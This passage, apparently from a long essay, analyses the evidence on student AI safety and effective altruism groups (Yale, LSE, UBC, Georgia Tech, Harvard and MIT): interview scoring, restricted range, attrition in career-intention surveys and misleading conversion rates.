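| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The group also interviewed 37 people in fall 2018 but published no correlation for that round.

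The highest correlation, 0.10, is very weak. At that correlation, a fellow's two ranks in a group of 15 typically differ by 5.8 places, compared with 6.1 if the rankings were unrelated. But the intervals are so wide that each round's results are compatible with anything from a useless interview to a very good one.

A round of 15 people could have produced a significant result only if the correlation had been strong. The smallest correlation that reaches the usual 5% threshold is approximately

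𝑟 = 𝑡/√(𝑡² + 𝑛 − 2) = 2.16/√(2.16² + 13) ≈ 0.51,

where 2.16 is the critical value of the 𝑡 statistic for 15 people. If the true correlation were a moderate 0.3, a round of this size would detect it less than one time in five. Four non-significant results are therefore about what one would expect even if the interviews were moderately informative.

Combining the four rounds, with each weighted by the width of its published interval, gives a correlation of about −0.04, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.30. A strong relationship between application scores and later engagement is therefore unlikely among the admitted fellows, but a modest one is possible.

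Woodside, who posts on the forum as ThomasW, accepted that the scoring might be good. But he argued that a group that uses interviews to reject people should have some evidence that they work, because interviews take a lot of time and leave room for unconscious bias. After two years, Yale had none. Another commenter objected that weak evidence can still improve a decision, and that the group should weigh the likely benefit of the scores against their drawbacks. Yale's choice still looks reasonable on that approach, because forty-odd hours is a lot of time for a ranking that may carry no information, particularly when the same hours could go into running another discussion group.

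### The problem of restricted range

The more serious objection is that McCurdy and Woodside could compare scores with engagement only among the people they had admitted, who mostly had high scores. When everyone's score is similar, differences in score can't explain much of the variation in engagement, even if scores strongly predict engagement across all applicants. Statisticians call this *restricted range*.

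A commenter used NBA basketball to illustrate the problem. Height has little correlation with pay among NBA players, but teams are still right to choose tall players. Almost everyone in the league is tall, and a shorter player who gets in usually has exceptional skill to make up for it. The commenter called this selecting on the dependent variable (the outcome), because teams choose players partly for the ability that later determines their pay.

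Yale may have selected fellows partly for qualities that predicted later engagement but weren't reflected in their scores. In summer 2020, each organiser picked four or five favourites from their own interviews, using the scores only as a guide. An applicant with a middling score needed some other appeal to get in. If that appeal also made people likely to stay involved, it would have further weakened the correlation between scores and engagement among fellows.

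A standard formula gives the size of the basic effect. Let 𝑅 be the correlation among everyone interviewed, and let 𝑢 be the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among everyone interviewed. The correlation among those admitted is then

𝑟 = 𝑢𝑅/√(1 − 𝑅² + 𝑢²𝑅²).

If scores follow a bell curve and the group admits strictly by score, 𝑢 is about 0.60 when it admits the top half, as in fall 2019, and 0.69 when it admits 15 of 22, as in the spring rounds. A correlation of 0.5 among interviewees would then shrink to 0.33 in fall 2019 and 0.37 in the spring, averaging about 0.34 over the four rounds, just above the combined interval. A correlation of 0.4 would shrink to about 0.26, within the interval. On these assumptions, Yale's data are evidence against a strong relationship among interviewees but not against a moderate one.

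Woodside replied that some rounds had rejected so few people that almost all interviewees became fellows. This exaggerates, since even the spring rounds turned away about seven of 22, but he was right that the problem was milder in those rounds.

McCurdy and Woodside's original argument was a better defence. If the scores could not distinguish among the people they admitted, they had no evidence that the last person admitted was any better than the first person rejected. That comparison is the one that matters to a group deciding whether to add a few places. The argument is much weaker for the lowest-scoring applicants, and Yale did keep a minimum standard, which required applicants to complete the form, attend the interview, commit the time and not express views plainly opposed to effective altruism.

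### What happened to rejected applicants

The commenter who raised the basketball example suggested measuring engagement among everyone who had applied. Woodside thought this would make little sense, because the organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The group admitted about 75 of the 151 people it interviewed over the five rounds.

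The number may be this low because the fellowship itself causes people to become engaged, or because rejection discourages people who would otherwise have come to events. Woodside suspected that both were true. The interviews may also have correctly identified the applicants who were never going to engage. In addition, many of the applicants rejected in summer 2020 attended other universities and could not easily have joined a group at Yale.

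Admitting applicants by lottery would remove the differences in interest and ability between those admitted and those rejected. A strict cutoff score would largely do the same for applicants just above and below it. Neither method would separate the benefit of the fellowship from the discouragement of rejection, because everyone who missed the fellowship would still have been rejected. Yale partly addressed this by guaranteeing good applicants a place in a later round if they reapplied. People with a guaranteed place have less reason to feel unwelcome, so their engagement while they wait would be a better guide to what happens without the course.

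Rejected applicants can also enter a field without joining the group that turned them down. Jones looked up a few applicants BlueDot had rejected from its March 2024 alignment course and found that some now seemed to be seriously trying to enter AI safety, or had succeeded. He concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. Their progress could equally mean that they didn't need the course.

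### The round that admitted everyone

In fall 2020, Yale admitted everyone it interviewed, which gave it a chance to avoid restricted range. Woodside said the group could analyze that whole population once enough time had passed. McCurdy and Woodside also planned to survey past fellows about their wider involvement in effective altruism and to test a scoring system based on checkboxes.

Yale does not appear to have published the follow-up. The forum's topic page for introductory fellowships, which has posts up to January 2026, does not list it.

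The closest evidence is Woodside's *Why student groups should run summer fellowships*, which reports how many fellows stayed involved in 2021 but does not compare them by interview score. Six of the 12 people who completed the summer fellowship stayed involved, compared with four of the 17 who completed the spring one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the summer fellowship about one time in seven.

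Five of the six were first-year students. Woodside thought they were easier to keep because they had few other commitments and were excited to get involved in university life. If he is right, free time may predict engagement better than the qualities Yale tried to assess in interviews.

### The LSE fellowship

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) ran a similar test after its first fellowship, for which it had rejected about 60% of applicants. It replaced individual interviews with video calls in which four to six applicants discussed an article, estimated an unfamiliar quantity and debated a moral trade-off while a facilitator took notes. It also scored written applications for altruism, academic and career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and prior understanding of effective altruism.

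As at Yale, the total score did not predict engagement. But when the LSE group separated the interview from the written application, it found that people with higher interview scores engaged much more and people with higher written scores engaged much less.

A simple case shows how adding such scores can hide both effects. Suppose the interview score 𝐼 and the written score 𝑊 are unrelated and equally spread out, and engagement is 𝐼 − 𝑊. The covariance of the total score with engagement is then

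Cov(𝐼 + 𝑊, 𝐼 − 𝑊) = Var(𝐼) − Var(𝑊) = 0,

so the total predicts nothing, although the two scores together predict engagement perfectly. McCurdy and Woodside published correlations only for their total, so the Yale scores could conceal something similar.

The negative effect of the written score came from the marks for open-mindedness and commitment. The LSE group suggested some explanations, such as committed fellows spending their spare time on extra reading instead of going to socials, but thought the small sample or poor measurement could also be responsible. The group measured engagement only during the fellowship, so the result is weak evidence of who stayed afterwards.

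The interview was better at predicting how well people contributed to discussions. A one standard deviation higher interview score went with a 0.74 increase in discussion quality, and none of the written criteria helped predict it. This is plausible, since the interview was a group discussion. However, if some of the same people judged both, a good early impression may have carried over into the later marks.

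The total score explained about 35% of the variation in a combined measure of performance, and the six separate scores explained 69%. Some of that improvement is bound to be spurious. With 20 fellows, for instance, six columns of random numbers would explain 32% of the variation on average (6/19). The group would need to test its preferred weights on a new round before relying on them.

LSE also had data on the applicants it rejected. Admitted applicants were more likely to engage later, but the difference disappeared once the group controlled for application scores. The group took this as a sign that the fellowship had not caused the difference. This is weak evidence because admission depended heavily on the scores, so there were few applicants with similar scores but different decisions to compare.

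AI safety programmes have also had difficulty predicting outcomes from applications. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of research fellows, across three rounds of 55 to 67 people. Even the link at BlueDot between application grades and facilitators' recommendations (𝑝 = 0.04) could be a fluke. Jones tested three outcomes, and chance would produce at least one result that strong about 12% of the time.

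### Demanding applications

A group that stops scoring applicants can still require an application that takes some work. Woodside thought Yale's form, background reading and interview had already discouraged less interested people, which may be one reason the scores added so little. One commenter proposed making the application so long that only the most interested people would finish it, then accepting nearly everyone who did.

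A longer application would probably raise the fellowship's completion rate, but other commenters saw two problems. Some of the most promising people are busy and will not fill in a long form for a course they know little about. One organiser had lengthened an application because fellows kept dropping out, but decided to shorten it again after reading the discussion. The people who do finish a long form may also be those who would have become involved without the fellowship, although they can still improve it for the other fellows.

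Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 20 places. With a long application, 18 fellows finish and 12 stay involved, but 10 of those 12 would have become involved anyway. With a short application, 12 finish and 7 stay involved, including 2 who would have become involved anyway. The long application raises the completion rate from 60% to 90%, but it lowers the number of people who become involved because of the fellowship from 5 to 2.

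## Strong attendance, small change in career plans: the University of British Columbia group

Courses can also look for an effect by asking participants about their career plans at the start and again at the end. The AI safety group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver did this in its first year, 2024–25. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that far more students turned up than they had expected, but few seemed to change their plans. The founders had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety.

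### Applications and attendance

More than 50 people came to the launch event, and 58 applied for the first introductory course. People could apply without having attended the launch, and the founders found department newsletters the most effective way to reach students, so attendance and applications are not successive stages. The founders accepted 32 applicants and divided them into four groups by availability and technical knowledge.

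| Stage of the autumn course | People | Share of those offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 58 | – |
| Offered a place | 32 | 100% |
| Answered a survey after session 1 | 22 | 69% |
| Answered a survey after session 7, the last | 16 | 50% |
| Wanted to facilitate the next course | 1 | 3% |

Some people may have attended without answering the survey, so the survey counts are minimums for attendance. At least half of those offered a place seem to have reached the last session. In the German course of winter 2023, the equivalent share was under a quarter, although that course accepted nearly everyone. Lucy and Josh thought their retention was strong compared with what they had heard from other groups.

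The course was also easy to attend. Participants met for two hours a week, read in silence for the first hour and discussed the reading in the second, with no work outside the meetings. The group provided dinner at C$10 to C$13 a head, which few UBC clubs can afford. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, recommends both food and reading during sessions. Both probably help people keep coming, but they also make attendance a weaker sign of interest, because it doesn't distinguish students who come partly for the dinner from those who are considering a new career.

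In the second term, 26 people applied for the introductory course, which ran with two groups. The founders had heard that such a drop from the first term was normal. Another 26 applied for 15 places on a technical course, which met for four hours on seven Thursday evenings. It used the curriculum of ARENA, a programme that teaches the machine learning skills needed for safety research. Few people dropped out, although other groups had warned that many would. Justice, the doctoral student who taught the course, mostly credited luck and the food. Participants got only halfway through the first chapter of the curriculum. Justice believed that other university groups, which met for eight hours a week, typically got halfway through the second.

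Attendance was lower at drop-in meetings. The policy reading group averaged about five people a session. After the founders left, their successors started a technical reading group. UBC AI Safety's event page, *F2025* (2025), lists 15 people at the group's first session and five at its third. Online sign-ups can overstate attendance. UBC AI Safety listed 60 people as "going" to its October 2024 social, but the founders reported that their three socials drew between 30 and somewhat over 50 people each.

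### Projects

The organisers tried twice to move people from the introductory course on to a project. They first offered an optional project during reading break, a short holiday in the middle of term. A few participants expressed interest, but nobody did one. They then held a one-day event like a small hackathon, and two people came.

Lucy and Josh blamed the design, since they thought reading break was a poor time for a project, and the one-day event fell in the week before final exams and had no mentors. They thought they should have made a project compulsory and told applicants in advance. BlueDot's 2024 results give this some support, since its course had a built-in project phase and drew far more submissions than the German course, where projects were optional. However, a compulsory project, like a long application, might put off some promising but busy students.

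The founders' successors planned to add a project to each course, using ideas the organisers had already scoped. *AI safety university organizing* reports that other groups have had mixed results at best from running their own research projects, and it generally favours sending members to outside programmes such as SPAR, which pairs people with research mentors. If UBC did the same, counting only projects run within the group would miss some of its most successful members.

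### The career survey

After the first and last sessions of the autumn course, participants anonymously rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The scale ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| | Session 1 | Session 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 22 | 16 |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |

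The mean rose by 0.28. Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but probably not a big one, which matched his impression as a facilitator. He forgot to repeat the survey in the second term.

A median of 3.5 among 22 whole-number answers means that 11 people answered 3 or lower and 11 answered 4 or higher. For the same reason, the 16 answers at session 7 split eight and eight. Exactly half of respondents therefore agreed with the statement both times, and the number who agreed fell from 11 to 8. The higher mean must come from differences in how strongly people agreed or disagreed.

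The difference could also easily be due to chance. If the answers had a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a five-point scale, comparing two separate groups of these sizes would give a margin of error of about 0.67, and the 95% interval for the change would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

### How people who leave can change the mean

A larger problem is that the two means come from different groups of people. Six fewer people answered at the end, and if the missing six were less interested than the rest, their absence alone would have raised the mean.

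The 22 answers at session 1 add up to 75 points, and the 16 at session 7 add up to 59. Suppose that all 16 had also answered at session 1, and let 𝐿 be the total of the first answers of the six who left. The 16 who stayed then began with a total of 75 − 𝐿, so their average change was

(59 − (75 − 𝐿))/16 = (𝐿 − 16)/16.

The result depends entirely on 𝐿, which nobody knows.

| First answers of the six who left | First mean of the 16 who stayed | Change among those who stayed |
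|---|---|---|
| All 2 | 3.94 | −0.25 |
| Average of 2.67 | 3.69 | 0 |
| Average of 3.41, like the whole group | 3.41 | +0.28 |
| All 4 | 3.19 | +0.50 |

If the six who left had all answered 2 at the start and nobody who stayed had changed their mind, the mean would have risen from 3.41 to 3.94. It rose only to 3.69, so in that case the people who stayed would have become less inclined towards the career on average. Of those 16 people, 11 would have agreed with the statement at the start and only eight at the end.

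The medians make it less likely that departures alone explain the rise. Three of the six leavers would need to have agreed at session 1 and the other three to have disagreed, nearly all of them strongly. That mixture is possible but odd, so some people probably did change their answers, perhaps in both directions.

People may have left because they lost interest, which would make the course look more effective than it was. If those who left were instead keen but busy, as Jones suspected of BlueDot's strongest applicants, the survey understates the change. The table may also greatly overestimate how many people answered both surveys. With 32 people on the course, it could be as few as six.

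Matching each person's two answers would solve much of this without giving up anonymity. In *Comparing Insomnia and Perceived Stress in Online vs. Frontal Learning*, researchers paired surveys using a code that each student made from letters in their own and their mother's first names and digits from their date of birth. In a group of 32, organisers could probably guess some of those codes, so it would be safer for each student to keep a random word. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If the correlation between first and second answers were 0.7, the margin of error with 16 pairs would be about 0.41 instead of 0.67.

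Codes would also show how the leavers had answered at the start. *A standardized educational implementation strategy improves operational Code Sepsis knowledge*, a study of hospital training in Colombia, made this kind of check by comparing first scores between people who could be matched and people who couldn't. The group could then send the leavers a short message asking why they had stopped and what they now planned. Some might not reply, as BlueDot found with its own dropouts, but at UBC even three replies would cover half of the gap between the two surveys.

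Even matched answers would not show that the course caused a change, since students' views of AI may shift over two months for other reasons. The 26 applicants the group rejected could have answered the same question in the same weeks for comparison, although they may have differed from those it accepted. The first survey also came after the launch event and session 1, so the starting figure already included any effect they had.

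### Intention as a proxy for a career

Even if a survey measured career intentions perfectly, some people would not act on them. Psychologists have mostly studied the gap between intention and action in health behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing so, which means that intention accounted for about 17% of the variation in behaviour.

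For a course, it matters more whether changing people's intentions changes what they do. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a vaccination study in Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. It also cites an estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act don't. The gap is probably wider for careers, because a student can start exercising without anyone's help but needs an employer or funder to work in AI safety.

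Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, add that strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones and are harder to change. If this applies to careers, an introductory course will mostly shift the weaker intentions, which are the least likely to lead to a job.

The UBC statement is also worded so narrowly that a participant who decided to work on algorithmic bias could honestly disagree with it. The founders had advertised the group as covering everything from extinction to bias and deepfakes, and most members cared mainly about present-day harms.

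A small shift is not unusual, though. Participants in ARENA's own programme rated their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them at 8.3 out of 10 at the start and 8.7 at the end, a rise of about 4% of the scale, compared with 7% at UBC. ARENA's participants had less room to increase their ratings because they had already committed to intensive training. Both programmes may do more to help people act on an intention than to create one, and a question about intention would not measure that.

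### Seven people in the field

Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and several more who are applying for jobs, internships or training. About 50 people took part in the group's programmes over the year, so the conversion rate is roughly 14% if all seven were among those 50. The founders guess that UBC AI Safety played a causal role in at least some of these careers.

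Seven people can enter the field even if the average answer changes little. Half of the respondents at session 1 already agreed with the career statement, and some of the seven may have been among them. A mean also changes little when only a few people change their answers, even by a lot. If two participants moved from 3 to 5, the mean of 16 answers would rise by 0.25, which is nearly the whole difference at UBC, and it would be a good result for the organisers if both took jobs in the field.

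The founders' original goals included having at least four people working on AI safety within two years "because of the group's existence". The count of seven exceeds that number, but it doesn't show how many of the seven are working on AI safety because of the group. For example, one later member, whom Lucy met at a dance class, already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He went on to win places on MATS and a fellowship at Anthropic. The group may have helped him, but it is doubtful that it deserves full credit. The founders also acknowledge that they never defined "working on AI safety".

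The count is also early. The founders' post seems to date from mid-2025, less than a year after the autumn course ended, so the count would miss anyone who takes longer to find a job.

Josh, who makes clear that this part of the post is his own view, had still expected more. He offers several explanations:

- Paid jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, and UBC has few role models, no faculty focused on the subject and no significant AI safety organisation nearby.
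- Some students face financial pressure or family expectations that rule out an uncertain career.
- Members may not believe in the importance of the problem strongly enough to train without pay while they apply, and it can take months or years to absorb the arguments.

If students are convinced but see no way into the field, mentors and paid places would help more than further reading, whereas more discussion might help those who are unconvinced. The survey measured only intention, so it could not separate the two explanations. A second statement, such as "I would take a paid job in this field if someone offered me one", would have helped. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative recommends more one-to-one conversations, arguing that people need more than reading before they leave their default career path.

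### The multiplier argument

Josh had started the group partly because of what fieldbuilders call the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a year persuading two equally able people to enter a field may contribute more than someone who spends that year working in it. 80,000 Hours' *Organise an effective altruism local group* applied this to students, who have many talented peers and can still easily change direction. Josh was more optimistic, giving some weight to the idea that students think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk could redirect many of them.

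The UBC results count against that version. Participants heard the arguments for seven weeks, and the share who intended to pursue the career stayed at half. These results cannot rule out slower effects, but Josh, a facilitator, had expected to see people change their plans and did not.

The basic multiplier argument needs much less. Suppose organisers spend 𝑇 years of full-time work on a group with 𝑁 participants, and the group raises each participant's chance of entering the field by 𝑑 on average. If each extra person works in the field for 𝑌 years, and each of those years is worth 𝑞 times a year of the organisers' own work, the group is worthwhile when

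𝑁 × 𝑑 × 𝑌 × 𝑞 > 𝑇.

With 50 participants, two years of organising, ten-year careers and people as able as the organisers (𝑞 = 1), 𝑑 needs to exceed only 0.4 percentage points, or one extra career for every five such groups. The figures other than the 50 are invented, but they show why UBC's survey can't establish whether 𝑑 is high enough, since 16 answers are too few to detect an effect that small.

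The required effect depends on how long each extra career lasts and how productive the recruits are. In early 2025 Josh argued in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* that AI may soon automate most of the research that new recruits would do, so groups should favour people who could contribute within two or three years. If each extra career lasts three years instead of ten, the required effect rises to 1.3 percentage points. That figure doubles if the recruits are also half as productive as the organisers would have been. The argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the funder's staff, also depends on how good the organiser's own work would be and how easily they can persuade people of similar talent.

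Supporters have sometimes claimed a far larger effect. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The recruitment opportunity* estimated that its best full-time campus organisers would each help around ten people a year into the most impactful roles, before a several-fold reduction for those who would have got there anyway. UBC's seven, also before any such reduction, is not far below ten, even though its organisers were volunteers. But CEA was counting people in exceptionally valuable roles, and "working in AI safety" is an easier standard to meet. CEA also cited a survey in which groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact of all local groups. An average across universities may therefore be misleading for a new group in a city with few AI safety jobs, and so may UBC's results for a group at Harvard.

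Organisers may benefit more than participants. Josh wrote that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been those of the organisers. Lucy spent the second term on a research fellowship in London, and both founders were moving into direct work when they handed the group over. Organising connected them to the field, though they were already interested enough to attend a three-day workshop on global risks before they started. Organising can also slow a career down. Another former organiser, replying to Josh's advice, regretted much of the time they had spent starting a university club because they could have used it to build research skills, and thought their direct work had since achieved considerably more.

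## Counting members and placements over several years: Georgia Tech, Harvard and MIT

UBC's founders counted the people who had entered the field after a single year. An older group can also count people who took longer, but its yearly totals mix students who joined at different times. Georgia Tech's AI safety group has published two yearly reports with enough figures to show this problem. The Harvard and MIT groups also date from 2022 and have published less, although we can trace what some of their early members did next.

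### Two years of figures from Georgia Tech

In 2024–25, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's introductory fellowship was a six-week technical course based on BlueDot's. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, reports over 160 applications and 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 participants. The group's 2025–26 figures, which it published in July 2026, also cover a policy course.

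| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 160 | 359 |
| Places | 96 to 128 | about 169 (47% of applications) |
| Still attending at the end | – | 50% (technical), 85% (policy) |
| Members | under 20% of fellows became "engaged members" | 50 to 100 "active members" |
| Placed in paid fellowships or full-time roles | – | more than 15 |

Applications more than doubled to 359, but 121 of those were for the policy course. Technical applications rose by roughly half, from about 160 to 238.

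The 47% acceptance rate combines two very different terms. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted about 80 of 244 applicants (33%) in the fall and 89 of 115 (77%) in the spring. It attributes the difference to the larger number of fall applications. It thinks it turned away several great applicants in the fall for lack of places, and advises other groups to run more fellowships because selection is noisy.

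The attendance figures compare the size of the discussion groups at the end with that at the start. If everyone accepted had started, about 63 people would have finished the technical course and 37 the policy course, or about 100 of the 169 accepted.

Yixiong and Parv describe the fellowship as "high recall and low precision", terms borrowed from the evaluation of search engines. Over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the fellowship (recall), but fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members (precision). Both percentages describe the same people, divided by different totals. If 𝐸 is the number of engaged members and 𝐹 the number of past fellows, the people who are both number more than 0.9𝐸 and fewer than 0.2𝐹, so

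𝐸 < (0.2/0.9)𝐹 ≈ 0.22𝐹.

At those rates, the group would need more than 225 past fellows to have 50 members, and more than 450 to have 100. It took in 265 to 297 fellows over the two years, plus some earlier ones, many of whom will have graduated. Fifty members is therefore plausible, but 100 would mean that the group had become much better at keeping people, or that "active" is an easier standard than "engaged" (the group defines neither word).

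Retention was worse in the programmes that were meant to follow the fellowship. In spring 2025 the group started technical study groups based on ARENA's curriculum with eight people, most of whom planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later about 40 people had taken part but only two still worked with the group, which closed the programme. Some of the others may be doing well elsewhere, but the group concluded that a demanding curriculum doesn't work without close contact. Fellows who did not become organisers also struggled to start research. Only two of six team projects were likely to produce something publishable, mainly because participants and managers lacked time.

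About half of the people who submitted an entry in a hackathon track went on to take the fellowship or become engaged members. This is much higher than the figure of under 20%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the hackathon figure counts enrolling in the fellowship as a success, while the other starts with people who had already enrolled. The hackathon figure also leaves out people who attended but submitted nothing.

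### Why 15 out of 150 is not a conversion rate

The Georgia Tech group reports more than 150 people accepted into its fellowships and more than 15 members placed in 2025–26. It does not calculate a conversion rate, and these figures can't provide one, because the 15 are not known to be a subset of the people accepted, the people who finished or the active members. Dividing 15 by the 150 people accepted gives 10%, dividing by the 100 or so who may have finished gives 15%, and dividing by the number of active members gives 15% to 30%.

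Some of the 15 joined earlier. Parv Mahajan co-wrote the 2024–25 report as one of the group's organisers. He later held an Astra fellowship, a research placement in Berkeley, and is now chief of staff to the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is presumably one of the 15, but he can't have been a newcomer among the 169. According to METR's *Parv Mahajan*, he had also evaluated AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks at Georgia Tech's applied research institute, so he had relevant experience outside the student group.

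Others may have been committed before the group did much for them. The organisers write that almost everyone who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in the field, "expressed interest in AI safety early on". It isn't clear whether "early" means before joining or soon afterwards. The second reading fits at least one person, a commenter on the report who now works on AI safety full-time and credits the group with a substantial role in introducing them to it.

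The total also combines fellowships and jobs. A fellowship may last only a few months and not lead to a job. If it does, one person has two placements. The group's list of where members have gone includes MATS, METR, the Georgia House of Representatives, a think tank and "many" SPAR projects. A SPAR project is not a job, so the list seems broader than the count of 15.

Even if every placed person had taken the fellowship, dividing one year's placements by the same year's intake would give the wrong answer whenever the size of the intake changed. Let 𝑝₀, 𝑝₁ and 𝑝₂ be the shares of an intake who find a first placement in the same year, the next year and the year after that. If 𝑁₀ is this year's intake, 𝑁₁ last year's and 𝑁₂ the one before, this year's placements are

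𝑃 = 𝑝₀𝑁₀ + 𝑝₁𝑁₁ + 𝑝₂𝑁₂.

Suppose the shares are 2%, 6% and 4%, so 12% of every intake eventually finds a placement. These percentages and the intakes in the table are invented.

| Year | Intake | Placements that year | Placements divided by intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (after intakes of 50 and 100) | 200 | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 | 6% |
| 4 | 100 | 2 + 12 + 4 = 18 | 18% |

The apparent rate triples although the course has not changed. Georgia Tech's intake grew in 2025–26, which would make a rate calculated this way too low. Some of Mahajan's fellow organisers may have joined through friends rather than through the fellowship. Counting people like them would make the rate too high, and the two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

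### Following one intake

A proper rate starts with a list of names. Georgia Tech could take the 80 or so people it accepted in fall 2025 and do the following:

1. Record what each person was doing when they were accepted. Twenty-two of the 80 were not students, and any who already worked in AI safety should be left out or reported separately.
2. Choose a date in advance, such as 12 or 24 months after the course began, and find out what everyone is doing then, including those who dropped out.
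3. Count people, not placements, and report jobs separately from temporary fellowships.
4. Divide by everyone on the list who was not already in the field.

The fall 2025 intake passed the 12-month mark in autumn 2026, so the group could make the first count. It could not yet include the spring 2026 intake, because most of those members had barely finished when the report came out in July.

Missing replies matter a great deal in a group this small. If all 80 people belonged on the list, 50 replied and 8 of those had a placement, the true share would be between 10% (if none of the other 30 had one) and 48% (if they all did). The true share is usually nearer the lower end, because people with good news are more likely to reply. The organisers could narrow the range by looking up the other 30 online. Even with complete records, chance would leave some uncertainty, since 8 out of 80 is compatible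 with an underlying rate of about 5% to 19%.

### Better selection or better teaching

The Georgia Tech organisers think they had better members in 2025–26 than the year before. Their main advice to other groups is to identify promising people during the fellowship and spend a lot of time on them, by recommending them for research projects, sending them to workshops and telling them they would make good organisers. The leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers. They also stress professionalism, because students considering a prestigious career may lose interest in a club if, for example, its food doesn't arrive.

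The group credits one-to-one meetings with three of its main successes, including Mahajan and Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student who went on to MATS. According to Georgia Tech, Matlin pulled together research during the fellowship that helped him apply, so both the meetings and the fellowship may have contributed.

In 2025 Yixiong and Parv also planned to put more effort into recruiting graduate students. Graduate students often need only to redirect their research, while a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for a job. For the fall technical course, the group accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants and 48% of all other applicants.

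Selection alone could produce a large rise in placements. Suppose that 20% of strong applicants find a placement and 2% of the others do, whatever the course is like. If strong applicants make up 30% of the intake, the overall rate is 7.4%. If they make up 60%, it is 12.8%. (A change in who answers can move an average in the same way, as in UBC's career survey.)

The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The 2024–25 report doesn't give the number of placements, so there is no earlier rate for comparison, and the group calls 2025–26 an outlier.

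In 2025–26, the group was far more selective in the fall than in the spring, so comparing the two terms could help test whether selection was the main cause of success. If it was, the fall fellows should have stayed longer and found more placements. But the group reports attendance by course, not by term, and the two intakes differed in other ways. In the fall, 28% of those accepted were not students and 59% took the course online, compared with 6% and 31% in the spring.

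The policy course accepted 36% of its applicants over the year and kept 85% of its participants, while the technical course accepted 53% and kept 50%. Selection may have improved retention, but policy fellows also studied different material, which they may have found easier.

The comparison casts some doubt on the group's plan to favour in-person fellowships, which rests on the impression that engagement is easier to maintain in person. Of the people accepted to the policy course, 63% were online, compared with 38% for the technical course. Meeting in person may still help within each course, and the group could check this by publishing attendance separately for online and in-person participants in each one.

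One-to-one meetings are especially hard to evaluate because organisers give most of them to the people they think will do well. Those people would probably do better than the rest even if the meetings had no effect. A fairer test would set aside the most and least promising fellows and offer extra meetings to a random half of the others. But to have a good chance of detecting a rise in placements from 10% to 20%, the test would need about 200 people in each half, which is more than Georgia Tech accepts in a year. A test across many groups, perhaps through an organisation like Kairos that supports them, would be more realistic. A single group could instead measure a more common outcome, such as joining a research project.

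### Harvard and MIT in 2022

The Harvard AI Safety Team began with almost no funnel. In spring 2022, after a semester of campus outreach about existential risk, its founders individually invited people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The rough criterion for admission was "considering career in alignment". The team soon reported more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering such careers. That share is close to worthless as a measure of what the group had achieved, because members were selected for considering those careers. Selecting them this way was still a sensible way to find a committed core.

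By late 2022, about 15 regulars from the two universities had become two large organisations. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment published a joint report on what had happened over three months:

| | Introductory technical course | Governance course |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | over 230 | – |
| Enrolled | about 130 | 15 |
| Still attending | about 60 (46% of those enrolled) | 14 (93%) |

The gap between the two courses resembles the one at Georgia Tech three years later. Fifteen people is a very small number, but finding a similar gap twice makes it a little less likely that Georgia Tech's selectivity explains the gap there.

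The technical course was losing people faster at MIT than at Harvard, though the joint report does not give separate numbers. The organisers suggested several causes: the MIT group had no office, the course began later in the term, fewer people joined with friends, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. They also noticed that many participants' favourite material, on interpreting the inner workings of neural networks, came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left.

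Participants in the Harvard and MIT course read during the meetings, which the organisers thought greatly improved comprehension and discussion. Georgia Tech, where many fellows skipped the reading, is now considering doing the same. This may well improve its discussions, but the Harvard and MIT course still lost more than half its participants, so the change probably won't solve Georgia Tech's attendance problem by itself.

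The organisers thought they had put too much effort into introductory programmes. They had planned to spend more time on machine learning skills and research, but received more great applicants than they expected and focused on the introductory course instead. At MIT, they neglected advanced meetings for existing members until late in the term, which they believed had held back the development of a community like the one at Harvard. More than a dozen organisers were each working over ten hours a week. That comes to at least 1,500 hours in three months, or about 25 hours for each person still attending the technical course, although some of those hours went into two retreats and an office.

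Georgia Tech's group still calls its introductory fellowships its most impactful offering because it finds its members through them. A group needs a way to find people, but if it has nothing for them to do after the introductory course, expanding the course mostly means that more people leave.

### What became of the groups and their early members

The Harvard and MIT groups both survived. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had 35 members and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. The MIT group now has an office, where its introductory course meets over dinner. Applicants for membership must have completed that course or have equivalent experience. The application takes about an hour, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*.

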